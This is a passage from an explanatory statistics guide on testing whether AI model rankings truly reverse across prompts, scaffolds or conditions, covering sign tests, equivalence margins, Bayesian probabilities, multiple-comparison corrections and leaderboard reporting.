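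| The intervention helped one system more | The change in the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors | Not established: 1.33 |
| The true order reversed | The gaps have opposite signs and each exceeds 1.645 standard errors | Not established: 0.71 and 0.95 |

### The measured order

Comparing the scores is enough to show that the observed order changed. When the systems are close, that change is weak evidence of a real reversal, because two equal systems change order in half of all pairs of independent runs.

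*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of shrinking a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compression, and drawing a different random sample was enough to reverse their measured order in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions, GPTQ led by an average of 0.58 points over five draws, with a 95% interval from 1.34 points behind to 2.24 ahead. The two compressed versions gave different results on 17.7% of the questions, but these differences almost cancelled out.

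### The change in the gap

To test for a differential response, testers subtract B's mark from A's on each question under both conditions, then subtract the old condition's difference from the new one's. The average of the resulting values is the change in the gap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of questions.

In the 500-question example, the new prompt changed A's result on 64 questions and B's on 80. If those changes are unrelated, the standard error of the change in the gap is √144 = 12 questions, or 2.4 points. The gap changed by 3.2 points, or 1.33 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 18% of the time, so the example doesn't establish even the second claim.

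Comparing significance is no substitute for this calculation, though some testers use it as one. A's lead can be significant under the old prompt but not under the new one even if the prompt made no difference. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, illustrate this with a hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug. The drug cut deaths by 27% among 500 older patients and by 29% among 260 younger ones, but only the result for older patients was significant, because the younger group was smaller. A direct test of the difference between the groups gave p = 0.89. Godolphin and colleagues add that such tests often have little power, so researchers sometimes accept p-values up to 0.10, but they should agree on this beforehand.

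A shuffling test can check many systems for reversals at once. *PerfArena* (2026) ranked 13 models by the performance of their code in seven programming languages. To test whether language affected the order, it shuffled the language labels within each problem and recalculated the average Kendall's tau between the languages' rankings. If the real rankings agree less than almost all the shuffled ones, language affects the order somewhere, but the test doesn't identify which models swapped.

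*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) counted the pairs of models that swapped order between languages. When judges scored the coherence of texts by six models, 5 of the 15 pairs changed order between Estonian and English (p = 0.05). The test behind this p-value shuffled the language labels separately for each model. If all scores are lower in one language, swapping the labels for only some models creates extra swapped pairs in the shuffled data, which can hide real reordering. Subtracting each language's average score before shuffling would avoid this.

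A clear differential response doesn't prove a reversal. Suppose A leads B by 4.0 points on 2,000 questions under the old prompt and trails by 0.3 under the new one, and each gap has a standard error of 1 point. If the two gaps are independent, the change of 4.3 points is about three standard errors, so the new prompt almost certainly helped B more than A. But B's new lead is only 0.3 standard errors, so A could easily still be ahead. The corrected answer key for DocRED and Yorke's verdict-only judge both produced this pattern.

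### The sign test for two conditions

To establish a reversal at the 5% level, the measured gaps must have opposite signs and each must be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. Russek-Cohen and Simon published this rule in 1993 for clinical trials. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, derived it again for economists before they found the earlier paper. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

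There is no need to raise the cut-off to 1.96, as testers often do when they run two tests. That correction is for studies in which passing either test is enough. Here both gaps must pass, which makes a false result less likely.

A false reversal is most likely when the systems are truly tied in one condition and A's lead in the other is so large that the measured gap there is certain to favor A. A false reversal then occurs only if the measured gap in the tied condition favors B by more than 1.645 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time. If the systems are tied in both conditions and the measured gaps are independent, both gaps must exceed 1.645 standard errors in opposite directions, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

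Miller and colleagues show that researchers who used the stricter correction can halve their p-values. Halving lowered the p-value from 0.043 to 0.0215 in a study of whether women who are more likely to have mammograms are more often overdiagnosed.

The cut-off of 1.645 is valid if the correlation between the errors in the two gaps is above about −0.75. The correlation is usually positive when testers use the same questions in both conditions, and the figures in the 500-question example imply a correlation of about 0.2. Below −0.75, the required cut-off rises toward 1.96, so a tester who can't estimate the correlation can safely use 1.96.

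The rule has little power when both true gaps are close to zero. Miller and colleagues constructed another test with a false-positive rate of exactly 5% whenever at least one true gap is zero, but they advise against using it. It can declare a reversal when the observed gaps are a hundredth of a standard error on either side of zero. They also prove that, for correlations above the −0.75 limit, any valid test that beats the simple rule must sometimes withdraw a finding when the evidence for it gets stronger.

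In the 500-question example, neither 0.71 nor 0.95 reaches 1.645. The p-value for the reversal is the one-sided p-value of the weaker gap, here 0.24. When the systems differ on few questions, an exact calculation is safer, such as the one-sided McNemar test that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses to detect lost accuracy. In this example, the probability that a fair coin would give A at least 52 of the 97 questions that only one system solved is about 27%.

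The choice between an exact and an approximate test can matter near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applied four tests to seven pairs of models within 2 points of each other. For six pairs, none of the tests found a difference. For the seventh, the approximate test gave p = 0.049 and an exact one gave p = 0.054.

The example would pass with the same percentages on a large enough benchmark. The z-values grow with the square root of the number of questions, so the baseline gap's z-value would reach 1.645 on a benchmark (1.645 / 0.71)², or about 5.4, times as large, which is about 2,700 questions. Planning for exactly 2,700 would be optimistic, because if the true gaps were +1.4 and −1.8 points, sampling error would leave at least one measured gap short of the cut-off in nearly two thirds of such tests.

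Some published reversals pass easily, including the one between the two Llama-2 models on MMLU and the one between LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K. The reversal between those last two models on MATH-500 is borderline. The scaffold reversal between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 clearly fails because both gaps are smaller than one standard error.

For a claim about a kind of prompt rather than one exact wording, the standard errors must also include the variation between wordings.

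### Why bootstrapping the product can fail

A reversal makes the product of the two gaps negative. As a shortcut, testers could resample the questions thousands of times, multiply the gaps each time, and declare a reversal if the product is positive in fewer than 5% of the resamples. Several published studies in other fields have used this method.

The shortcut is valid if the errors in the two gaps are independent, but the simple rule is then easier and more powerful. If the errors are correlated, Miller and colleagues prove that its chance of declaring a reversal can be anywhere between 0 and 100%, whether or not a reversal exists.

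Suppose the systems are tied in both conditions and the errors in the two measured gaps are almost perfectly negatively correlated. When error favors A in one condition, it nearly always favors B in the other, so the measured gaps nearly always have opposite signs. The resampled gaps follow the same pattern, so their product is almost always negative and the testers declare a reversal that doesn't exist. With an almost perfect positive correlation, they would hardly ever declare a reversal between close systems, even a real one.

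The shortcut fails because the resamples center on the measured gaps, while a valid test must be based on the results expected if there were no reversal. Near zero, the product of the gaps also has a skewed distribution, which makes ordinary bootstrap intervals unreliable. Testers can still use the hierarchical bootstrap to estimate the two standard errors and the correlation, then apply the 1.645 rule to the measured gaps.

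### More than two conditions

With several conditions, the question becomes whether A truly leads in at least one and B in at least one other. Gail and Simon's test adds up the squared z-values of the conditions in which A leads, does the same for B, and takes the smaller sum, Q. For k conditions, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, calculates the p-value as

p = Σ C(k − 1, h) × 0.5^(k − 1) × P(χ²ₕ > Q), summed over h from 1 to k − 1

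where C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from k − 1, and χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. With two conditions, the formula reduces to the one-sided p-value of the weaker gap.

Suppose A leads under two prompts, with z-values of 2.5 and 1.4, and B leads under two others, with z-values of 1.7 each. The squared z-values sum to 8.21 for A and 5.78 for B. Q is the smaller sum, 5.78, which gives a p-value of 0.042. Neither of B's leads would be significant on its own after a correction for four prompts, but the combined test is significant at the 0.05 level.

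The formula assumes that the gaps are independent, which is rarely true when all the prompts use the same questions. B's two leads could both come from the same few questions that happened to favor B. In an extreme case, A has a very large lead under one prompt and the systems are tied under the other three, where the measured gaps share exactly the same error. Testers would then find a false reversal about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

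In *Testing Sign Agreement*, Kim (2026) developed tests that allow any correlation between the gaps and any fixed number of conditions, k. The simplest test takes the largest z-value in A's favor and the largest in B's, and indicates a reversal if the smaller of the two exceeds a cut-off. For independent gaps, the cut-off is the 0.95^(1/(k − 1)) quantile of the standard normal distribution.

| Conditions | Cut-off |
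|---|---|
| 2 | 1.645 |
| 3 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 2.53 |
| 48 | 3.06 |

The exponent contains k − 1 because, in the worst case, A has a huge lead in one condition and ties in all the others, so B has k − 1 chances to appear ahead. Positive correlations lower the cut-off, so the table is safe when all the correlations are positive or zero. The four-prompt example doesn't pass, since 1.7 is below 2.12. Kim also provides a version that sums squares, like Gail and Simon's, but allows for correlation.

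These cut-offs also apply when testers pick the two most contrasting conditions after seeing all the results, because the test already assumes they chose the largest lead on each side.

Kim's second test uses the data to rule out some of the worst cases. If A clearly leads under eight of ten prompts, only the other two could produce a false reversal, so correcting for all ten is stricter than necessary. The test first builds a confidence region for the true gaps, then sets the cut-off using only the no-reversal cases inside that region. With eight very large leads and independent gaps, the cut-off falls from 2.53 to about 2.00. With only two conditions, the first test is always better.

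Each test has two versions, one that relies on the normal distribution and one that uses a specially designed bootstrap. In simulations with 250 observations, eight conditions and heavily skewed data, some normal versions produced false positives up to 9.2% of the time, while the bootstrap versions stayed close to 5%. The differences between two similar systems' marks are usually fairly symmetric, so these extra false positives are more likely when one system is far ahead.

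When two systems are compared across an ordered series of conditions, such as increasing numbers of attempts, testers can plot the gap between their scores and draw a confidence band around the whole curve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) requires the band for the reinforcement-trained model's lead to lie entirely above zero at some smaller number of attempts and entirely below zero at a larger one. Showing only that this model falls behind somewhere is not enough, because a model that was worse throughout would also pass that test.

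With dozens of conditions, even these methods can be too strict, because every condition that clearly favors A makes it harder to show that B leads anywhere. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) proposes setting aside p-values above a threshold such as 0.5 and rescaling the rest. In a test for a lead by B, a threshold of 0.5 removes the conditions in which A is ahead and doubles the remaining p-values. In the paper's simulations with 100 groups, this improved the power to detect a real crossover.

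*Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) reports that a newer test of this kind lowers the p-value for Gail and Simon's breast cancer data from 0.088 to 0.040. Testers should therefore choose the test before they see the results. The newer test assumes independence, so it suits separate groups of patients better than prompts that share questions. Heller and Solari's own method also gives minimum counts with 95% confidence, such as "A leads in at least five conditions and B in at least two".

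### What proof costs

Suppose the true gaps are +1 and −1 percentage points, 20% of the questions in each condition are solved by only one of the two systems, and the two gap estimates are independent. For an 80% chance that both gaps pass the sign test, each must pass with probability √0.8, or 89.4%. Each true gap must therefore be 1.645 + 1.250 = 2.895 standard errors from zero. With n questions per condition, the standard error is √(0.2/n), and solving 0.01 = 2.895 × √(0.2/n) gives about 16,800 questions per condition.

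The test needs more questions than the 14,042 in MMLU. With two systems and two conditions, that comes to about 67,000 answers. If the gaps are positively correlated, the chance of success falls from 80% to 79% at worst.

| True gaps, in points | Questions to show a differential response | Questions to show a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 31,400 | 67,000 |
| +1 and −1 | 7,850 | 16,800 |
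| +2 and −2 | 1,960 | 4,190 |
| +3 and −1 | 1,960 | 12,400 |
| +5 and −5 | 310 | 670 |

The intervention changes the gap by 4 points in both the third and fourth rows, but proving the reversal takes about three times as many questions in the fourth, because the number needed depends mostly on the smaller gap. Showing a differential response takes fewer questions, and a positive correlation reduces that number further. A correlation of 0.5 halves the figures in the middle column.

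Narrow leads are therefore the most likely to reverse, and their reversals are the hardest to prove. With an s of 2.6 points, a 0.5-point lead has a 42% chance of reversing. But a benchmark needs about 49,500 questions to have an 80% chance of establishing that A was initially ahead, even if B ends up 10 points ahead. Establishing a 5-point lead takes only about 500 questions, but that lead has a 3% chance of reversing. Most true reversals between close systems will stay unproven unless the benchmark is very large.

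### Showing that two systems are tied

A sign test that fails to detect a reversal does not show that the order stayed the same. A nonsignificant gap also does not show a tie, because no finite experiment can show that a gap is exactly zero. Hudson and Shojaie found that the standard likelihood-ratio method can never establish that an effect is present in one group and completely absent in another. The same limit applies to a claim such as "A led under the old prompt, but the systems are level under the new one".

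In an equivalence test, testers decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 2 points, and use that as the margin. They declare a tie if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within 2 points of zero. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. In the 500-question example, the 90% intervals run from −1.8 to +4.6 points at baseline and from −4.9 to +1.3 after the intervention. Both intervals include zero and extend beyond the margin, so the data establish neither a reversal nor a tie.

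Singh calculates the number of questions needed as d × ((1.645 + 0.84) / m)², where d is the share of questions that only one system solves and m is the margin, both written as decimals. Singh says this gives an 80% chance of success if the systems are equal, but the real chance is 60% because the test can fail at either end of the margin. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 80% and raises the number of questions by 39%. With a 2-point margin, comparing GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K would then take about 3,780 questions instead of the paper's 2,730, and the baseline comparison in the 500-question example would take about 4,150. A 1-point margin would take four times as many.

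Developers rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and in no case had the developers stated a margin in advance.

A difference can be statistically clear and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four showed statistically clear differences between the two languages, but of at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed as equivalent with a margin of 10 points. A reversal from +0.5 to −0.5 points could also be real but too small to matter.

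The margin should be smaller than any lead that would change the decision. A 10-point margin would be useless for most comparisons of competing systems, because it would treat nearly all their leads as ties. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance for 28 pairs of models and also reported results for 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice of margin matters.

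### The probability of a reversal

Someone who has to choose a system may prefer a probability to a verdict of "not established". Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a statement of how likely different gaps were before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally likely, and independent errors, the 500-question example gives these probabilities:

| | B truly leads with the new prompt | A truly leads with the new prompt |
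|---|---|---|
| A truly leads at baseline | 63% | 13% |
| B truly leads at baseline | 20% | 4% |

A company that will use the new prompt needs only the first column. B has an 83% probability of being the better choice, whether or not the order reversed.

The 63% depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior for each gap treats the leader under one prompt as independent of the leader under the other, so the probability of a reversal is 50% before any data are collected. Most interventions change gaps by only a few points. If the prior gives the change in the gap a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the value measured for a change of human raters, the probability that the lead passed from A to B falls to about 41%. Testers should therefore report the prior and show the result under at least one other.

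With a flat prior, calculating the probability of a reversal is essentially the same as bootstrapping the product of the gaps. Declaring a reversal whenever that probability exceeds 95% can therefore produce a false positive rate far above 5% if the errors are strongly negatively correlated.

Bayesian methods can also handle ties. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of language tasks in software engineering, calculates three probabilities for each pair: that A is better, that B is better, and that they are practically equal. It draws a conclusion only if one of the three reaches 95%. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses the same approach, with a margin of 0.01 on its scales below which it treats a pair as practically equal. To establish a meaningful reversal this way, testers would need to show that A is better under one condition and B under the other, each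 by more than the margin.

### Many pairs and hand-picked conditions

Testing many pairs makes false findings more likely. PerfArena's 13 models form 78 pairs, and at the 5% level about four of them would show a significant difference by chance if all the models were equal. *PerfArena* uses Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. To count as significant, the smallest of the 78 p-values must be below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006, and the threshold loosens slightly for each one after it.

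Pairing can recover some of the statistical power lost by correcting for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and recommends both pairing and correcting for the number of model pairs.

In their multilingual judge study, published in August 2026, Mahmood and colleagues corrected for the number of pairs but not for the choice of languages. Six judge models scored the results of 55 software tasks in eight prompt languages. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges had opposite orders in at least two languages. For each of these seven pairs, the researchers ran a one-sided test in each of two languages and kept the larger p-value, which is the two-condition sign test. All seven pairs passed after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share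 of false findings among all findings below 5%.

However, they chose the two languages from the same data. For each pair of judges, they took the two languages whose gaps had the most negative product, which are those with the largest lead on each side. The 1.645 rule assumes that testers chose the two conditions without looking at the results. With eight languages to choose from, Kim's cut-off is 2.44 if the gaps are independent.

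The effect of this choice can be estimated from the published p-values. Reversing the Benjamini–Hochberg correction recovers the original p-values. Replacing each p with 1 − (1 − p)⁷ allows for the choice among eight languages, and the correction for 15 pairs can then be reapplied.

| Pair of judges | Published p-value | After allowing for the choice of languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000007 |
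| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000008 | 0.00005 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0019 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0019 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0031 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0119 | 0.082 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0246 | 0.17 |

Five of the seven reversals still pass, so the choice of languages weakens the result but doesn't overturn its main conclusion that the order of some judges depends on the language. The other two fail but could still be real. All eight languages used the same 55 tasks, so the gaps are probably positively correlated, which would make the correct p-values lower than those in the last column. Mahmood and colleagues could settle this by applying Kim's test to the task-level scores.

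These p-values account only for variation between tasks, so another translation into Spanish might give a different order. A follow-up study could name two languages for each pair in advance, run new tasks, and use the 1.645 cut-off without correcting for the choice of languages.

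## Reporting how stable a ranking is

Most leaderboards give each system one score and one rank, which don't show whether the order would stay the same with another prompt, or even in a rerun. Testers who have varied the conditions can report this on a single page.

### A sample report

Suppose two invented systems, A and B, answer 2,000 questions under seven prompts, with two runs per prompt. The testers choose the prompts in advance and later leave one out because of a technical problem. Their report could look like this:

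| Prompt | A | B | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (baseline) | 71.6% | 68.7% | +2.9 | +1.2 to +4.6 |
| Answer options shuffled | 71.1% | 68.6% | +2.5 | +0.8 to +4.2 |
| Customer service instructions | 72.4% | 70.3% | +2.1 | +0.4 to +3.8 |
| Answer in a fixed data format | 70.2% | 68.6% | +1.6 | −0.1 to +3.3 |
| Short reasoning first | 75.0% | 74.6% | +0.4 | −1.3 to +2.1 |
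| Long reasoning first | 77.3% | 79.7% | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |

- Finding: A leads when the systems answer directly, and B leads when they reason at length first.
- Largest differential response: −5.3 points, from the baseline to long reasoning (95% interval −7.5 to −3.1).
- Minority share: 1 of 6 prompts (17%).
- Swaps on a plain rerun: 1 of 6 prompts. With short reasoning, A led by 0.9 points in the first run and trailed by 0.1 in the second.
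- Reversal test: the largest leads are 3.3 standard errors for A and 2.8 for B. Both exceed 2.39, the cut-off for seven conditions.
- Tried and left out: a second data format. The software could read only 62% of B's answers, and A led by 27 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong.
- Not varied: language, token limit, tools.

The gaps and their intervals are the most useful part, because a reader can pick the prompt closest to their own. Intervals for the two separate scores can't replace the intervals for the gaps, because they don't account for the pairing.

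The differential response is worth publishing even if the ranking does not reverse. Readers can combine it with figures from other pairs to estimate how likely the same two prompts are to reverse the ranking of another close pair.

A report should give the minority share as counts as well as a percentage. Li and colleagues, who introduced the share for safety benchmarks, also calculated it for a reduced set of four conditions. It reached 50%, the highest possible value, on four of their five benchmarks, but with four conditions that takes only a two-two split. Such a split shows that a reversal exists but is little evidence of how common reversals are. The share also understates how often testers would disagree. In the sample report, two testers who picked different prompts would name different leaders for 5 of the 15 possible pairs of prompts, or 33%.

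Researchers who rerun a benchmark should report how stable the ranking is, as well as how often individual verdicts repeat. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark with 25 ranked entries, only 79% of individual test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions. But the entries' scores from any two repetitions correlated at 0.98 or higher, because most of the noise averaged out. A reader who saw only the 79% would expect far more changes in rank than the scores suggest.

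The list of conditions must include those the testers dropped. Otherwise, readers can't choose the right cut-off for the reversal test or check whether the testers had good reason to drop them.

### Four summary measures compared

A leaderboard with dozens of systems has too many pairs for a full report on each, so testers summarize. The choice of summary matters, as six invented systems show:

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
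|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| D | 84% | 77% | 76% | 83% | 75% |
| E | 72% | 73% | 71% | 74% | 72% |
| F | 68% | 69% | 66% | 70% | 67% |
| G | 61% | 63% | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| H | 55% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 54% |

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between two prompts | 0.92 | Which systems swap |
| Range of ranks | 1 to 2 for C and D, fixed for the others | How often each rank occurs |
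| Most frequent leader | C, under 3 of 5 prompts | Everything below first place |
| Minority share for C and D | 2 of 5 prompts (40%) | The size of the gaps |

The winner changes under two of the five prompts, even though a tau of 0.92 suggests a stable ranking. If G and H had swapped under those prompts instead of C and D, tau would still be 0.92 and C would always come first. Tau gives every pair equal weight, while most readers care about which systems are at the top. In longer lists, a swap at the top affects tau even less. Among 50 systems, swapping the first two lowers tau only from 1 to 0.998.

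The range of a system's ranks can exaggerate instability, because one odd prompt can widen it and adding conditions can never narrow it. A system that ranks second under 99 prompts and ninth under one has the same range as a system that often moves between second and ninth.

A reasonable minimum for a leaderboard is to report which system leads most often and how many times it leads, the range of ranks for each system, and the minority share for each pair of neighboring systems. Tau is mainly useful for comparing the effects of different kinds of change on the same set of systems.

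Two conditions can also produce very different rankings even when the average tau or correlation across all pairs is high. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranked models by how easily training on a narrow set of bad examples made them misbehave more widely. Across its 13 training datasets, the average Spearman correlation between two datasets' rankings was 0.80, but the least consistent pair, one dataset on mathematics and one on medicine, had a correlation of 0.33. The study also removed each dataset in turn, and the overall ranking's correlation with the original never fell below 0.905. This check is weaker than it sounds because each new ranking still used 12 of the original 13 datasets.

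Which benchmark looks less stable can depend on the measure. In Li and colleagues' data, the average tau was 0.13 on ToxiGen and 0.14 on BBQ, so the rankings on ToxiGen agreed slightly less. But the highest minority share was 35% on ToxiGen and 44% on BBQ, which makes BBQ look less stable. The two measures can differ because tau averages over all three pairs of models, while the highest minority share describes only the least stable pair.

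Any of these numbers needs a baseline. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) ranked models on 200 random subsamples of the test data to estimate how low tau could fall by chance. It then chose subsamples with increasing amounts of a feature, such as noisy or ambiguous questions, and counted the rankings that differed from the original by more than chance would explain. The makeup of the test data affected the rankings less than it affected the scores. Testers can set a similar baseline for prompts by publishing the tau between reruns of the same prompt beside the tau between different prompts.

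### Naming a winner when conditions disagree

Someone may still need a single answer. There are several ways to get one, and for C and D they disagree:

| Rule | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average over the prompts | 78% | 79% | D |
| Highest score on the worst prompt | 77% | 75% | C |
| Highest score on each system's best prompt | 79% | 84% | D |
| First under the most prompts | 3 | 2 | C |
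| Highest score on the prompt closest to actual use (here, prompt 2) | 79% | 77% | C |

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on its purpose. A developer who builds one application can find the prompt that suits the model and keep it, so the relevant measure is the model's score with its best prompt. A company that publishes a new model doesn't know how people will phrase their requests, so it should report the average score across prompts.

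The choice makes a large difference in their data. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first by best prompt, with 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all prompts. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instructions were not the top three by either measure.

For a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

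best × (1 − (best − average))

The term in brackets lowers the score of a model whose best result is far above its average. By this formula, D beats C, 0.80 to 0.78. However, the penalty can also lower a model's score when its best result improves. A model that averages 60% and reaches 80% on its best prompt scores 0.64. If it reached 90% with the same average, it would score 0.63, although no user would be worse off for having a better prompt available. Testers who use the formula should publish both the average and the best result.

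An average also mostly reflects the ten prompts if it combines ten nearly identical prompts with one very different one. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a related problem with suites that average several benchmarks, where a poor result on any one task can ruin a model's overall standing. Testers can reduce the problem by grouping similar conditions and weighting each group by how often it occurs in practice.

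Ranking systems by their worst-case score is right when someone else can choose the condition and has a reason to pick the one where the system does worst. A person trying to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot will keep rewording the request until something works, so a model that refuses reliably under nine prompts and fails under the tenth gives little protection. For ordinary uses, the worst case is too pessimistic. It is also noisy, because the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance.

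A buyer with a known use should rely mainly on the results from the condition closest to that use and give the others little weight. This is the only rule in the table that doesn't depend on which other prompts the testers included. The buyer still needs enough questions under that condition to tell the systems apart.

### Declaring a tie

Testers who have no reason to prefer one condition can decline to name a winner. The November 2026 audit by Lu and colleagues tested a rule for doing this. Under the rule, testers put the scores from each condition on a common scale, average them, and resample the test items to get an interval for the difference between two systems. If the interval includes zero, they report a tie.

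The main test used 16 German-to-English and 15 Chinese-to-English machine translation systems. The conditions were three automatic scoring methods: BLEU, BERTScore and chrF, which compares overlapping runs of characters. Fourteen pairs of systems changed order between methods, and the rule classed all 14 as ties. Any one method alone, with the same kind of interval, would have classed only 9 or 10 of them as ties.

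| | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 120 | 105 |
| Reversals that the rule declared ties | 11 of 11 | 3 of 3 |
| Ties declared | 56 | 25 |
| "False" ties | 37 (66%) | 22 (88%) |

The drawback is a large number of ties. Almost half of the German pairs and a quarter of the Chinese ones ended without a winner. Lu and colleagues call a tie false if at least one scoring method on its own clearly separated the two systems. Most of the ties were false by that definition, but the word is misleading because a scoring method can rank the worse translation higher with great confidence. A false tie is therefore a disagreement between methods and not necessarily a mistake. Single methods had similar rates of false ties, from 59% to 71% for German and 86% to 91% for Chinese, so averaging was not the main cause.

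The rule did less well on other data. On translations from a later year, it declared ties for 132 of 180 reversals (73%), compared with 69% for the best single method. A stricter version, which declares a tie whenever any of the methods involved in a reversal does, declared ties for 89% of the reversals, but 72% to 91% of its ties were false. On the DocRED comparisons, the original rule declared ties for only 3 of 13 reversals.

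Lu and colleagues suggest checking beforehand how many pairs change order. The rule detected every reversal on the datasets where fewer than 10% of pairs changed order, but failed on DocRED, where 57% did. They call this guideline provisional because it is based on very few datasets. For data like DocRED, they advise choosing the best condition first, for example by deciding which answer key is correct.

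The sample report shows why averaging can miss a reversal. A's average lead over the six prompts is 1.2 points. If the errors in any two gaps have a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval for that average is about 0.2 to 2.2 points. A would win under a rule based on the average, even though B clearly leads with long reasoning. If the testers treat the six prompts as a sample of all the prompts people might use, the interval widens to −0.9 to 3.2 points, and the result is a tie. A report that declares ties should state which interval it uses.

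A tie under such a rule means only that the data did not settle the order, not that the systems passed an equivalence test.

### Whether to publish a single ranking

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the best-known case for rankings in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025). He argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than scores do, and are therefore the main scientific product of a benchmark. He also considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

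The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems draws its evidence largely from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, the field's central benchmark, also did better on many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

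Language models show a similar pattern. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether a combined ranking from one set of benchmarks predicts the ranking on others. On four benchmarks outside the original set, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.887 for the AA Index, an existing combined score. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, these correlations mean that about 11% of model pairs were in the opposite order for the combined ranking and 15% for the AA Index.

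The study's second measure suggests that those were pairs of similarly strong models. The correlations between the rankings fell to 0.632 and 0.371 once the part of each ranking explained by the models' general standing was removed. A combined ranking therefore predicts well that a strong model will beat a weak one on a new benchmark, but predicts much less well which of two similar models will win.

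The ImageNot results also have limited bearing on commercial language models, because every design received the same training on the same data. Language model developers each train on different data, and the train-before-test results suggest that unequal preparation can distort rankings.

By contrast, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a ranking of agents is incomplete without the scaffold. When they tested three models with three scaffolds, each model came first, by a small lead, under exactly one scaffold, so a single ranking would have shown only one of the three winners. They say testers can either fix one scaffold for all models and limit the claim to that scaffold, or vary the scaffold systematically and report how many pairs reversed.

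Testers can also publish a partial order, which ranks two systems only if the data separate them. This would change much of the ranking in *MÖVE*, the German public sector benchmark. On its overall score, 10 of 39 models were statistically level with the leader, and only 6 of the 38 neighboring pairs had intervals that didn't overlap. Neighboring scores were 0.007 apart on average, while a typical interval was 0.016 wide. A paired comparison would probably separate more of the models, but most of the 39 rank numbers would still mean little.

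A partial order can make fine distinctions with enough data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) ranked models that almost never solved the problems. It calculated intervals wide enough to hold for all pairs at once, ranked one model above another only when the intervals separated them, and looked for the longest chain of models in which each was clearly better than the next. The seven weakest models in the chain for AIME, a mathematics competition, succeeded in between 0.06% and 0.81% of attempts. Because the intervals cover all pairs together, the researchers could choose any subset of models afterwards without a further correction.

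Hardt's evidence mostly concerns systems that are far apart and have had similar preparation, where rankings carry over well, while his critics' examples are mostly close pairs under different setups. A leaderboard can account for both by listing systems in groups, with no order inside a group, and adding a note wherever a change of condition clearly reverses two systems. For the pair in the sample report, the note would read, "A leads on direct answers, B with long reasoning."

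### Choosing conditions in order to win

A company that wants its system to rank first can test many conditions and publish only one. Suppose two systems are equally good and the measured gaps between them under different conditions are independent. A company that tries ten conditions has a 22% chance of finding at least one in which its system leads by more than 1.96 standard errors. With 48 conditions, the number in Li and colleagues' main grid, the chance is 70%. Using the same questions in every condition usually lowers these figures. If conditions actually favor different systems, the company is more likely to find such a lead, and no significance test will reveal that it selected the condition.

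The same selection can happen with systems instead of conditions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high by chance.

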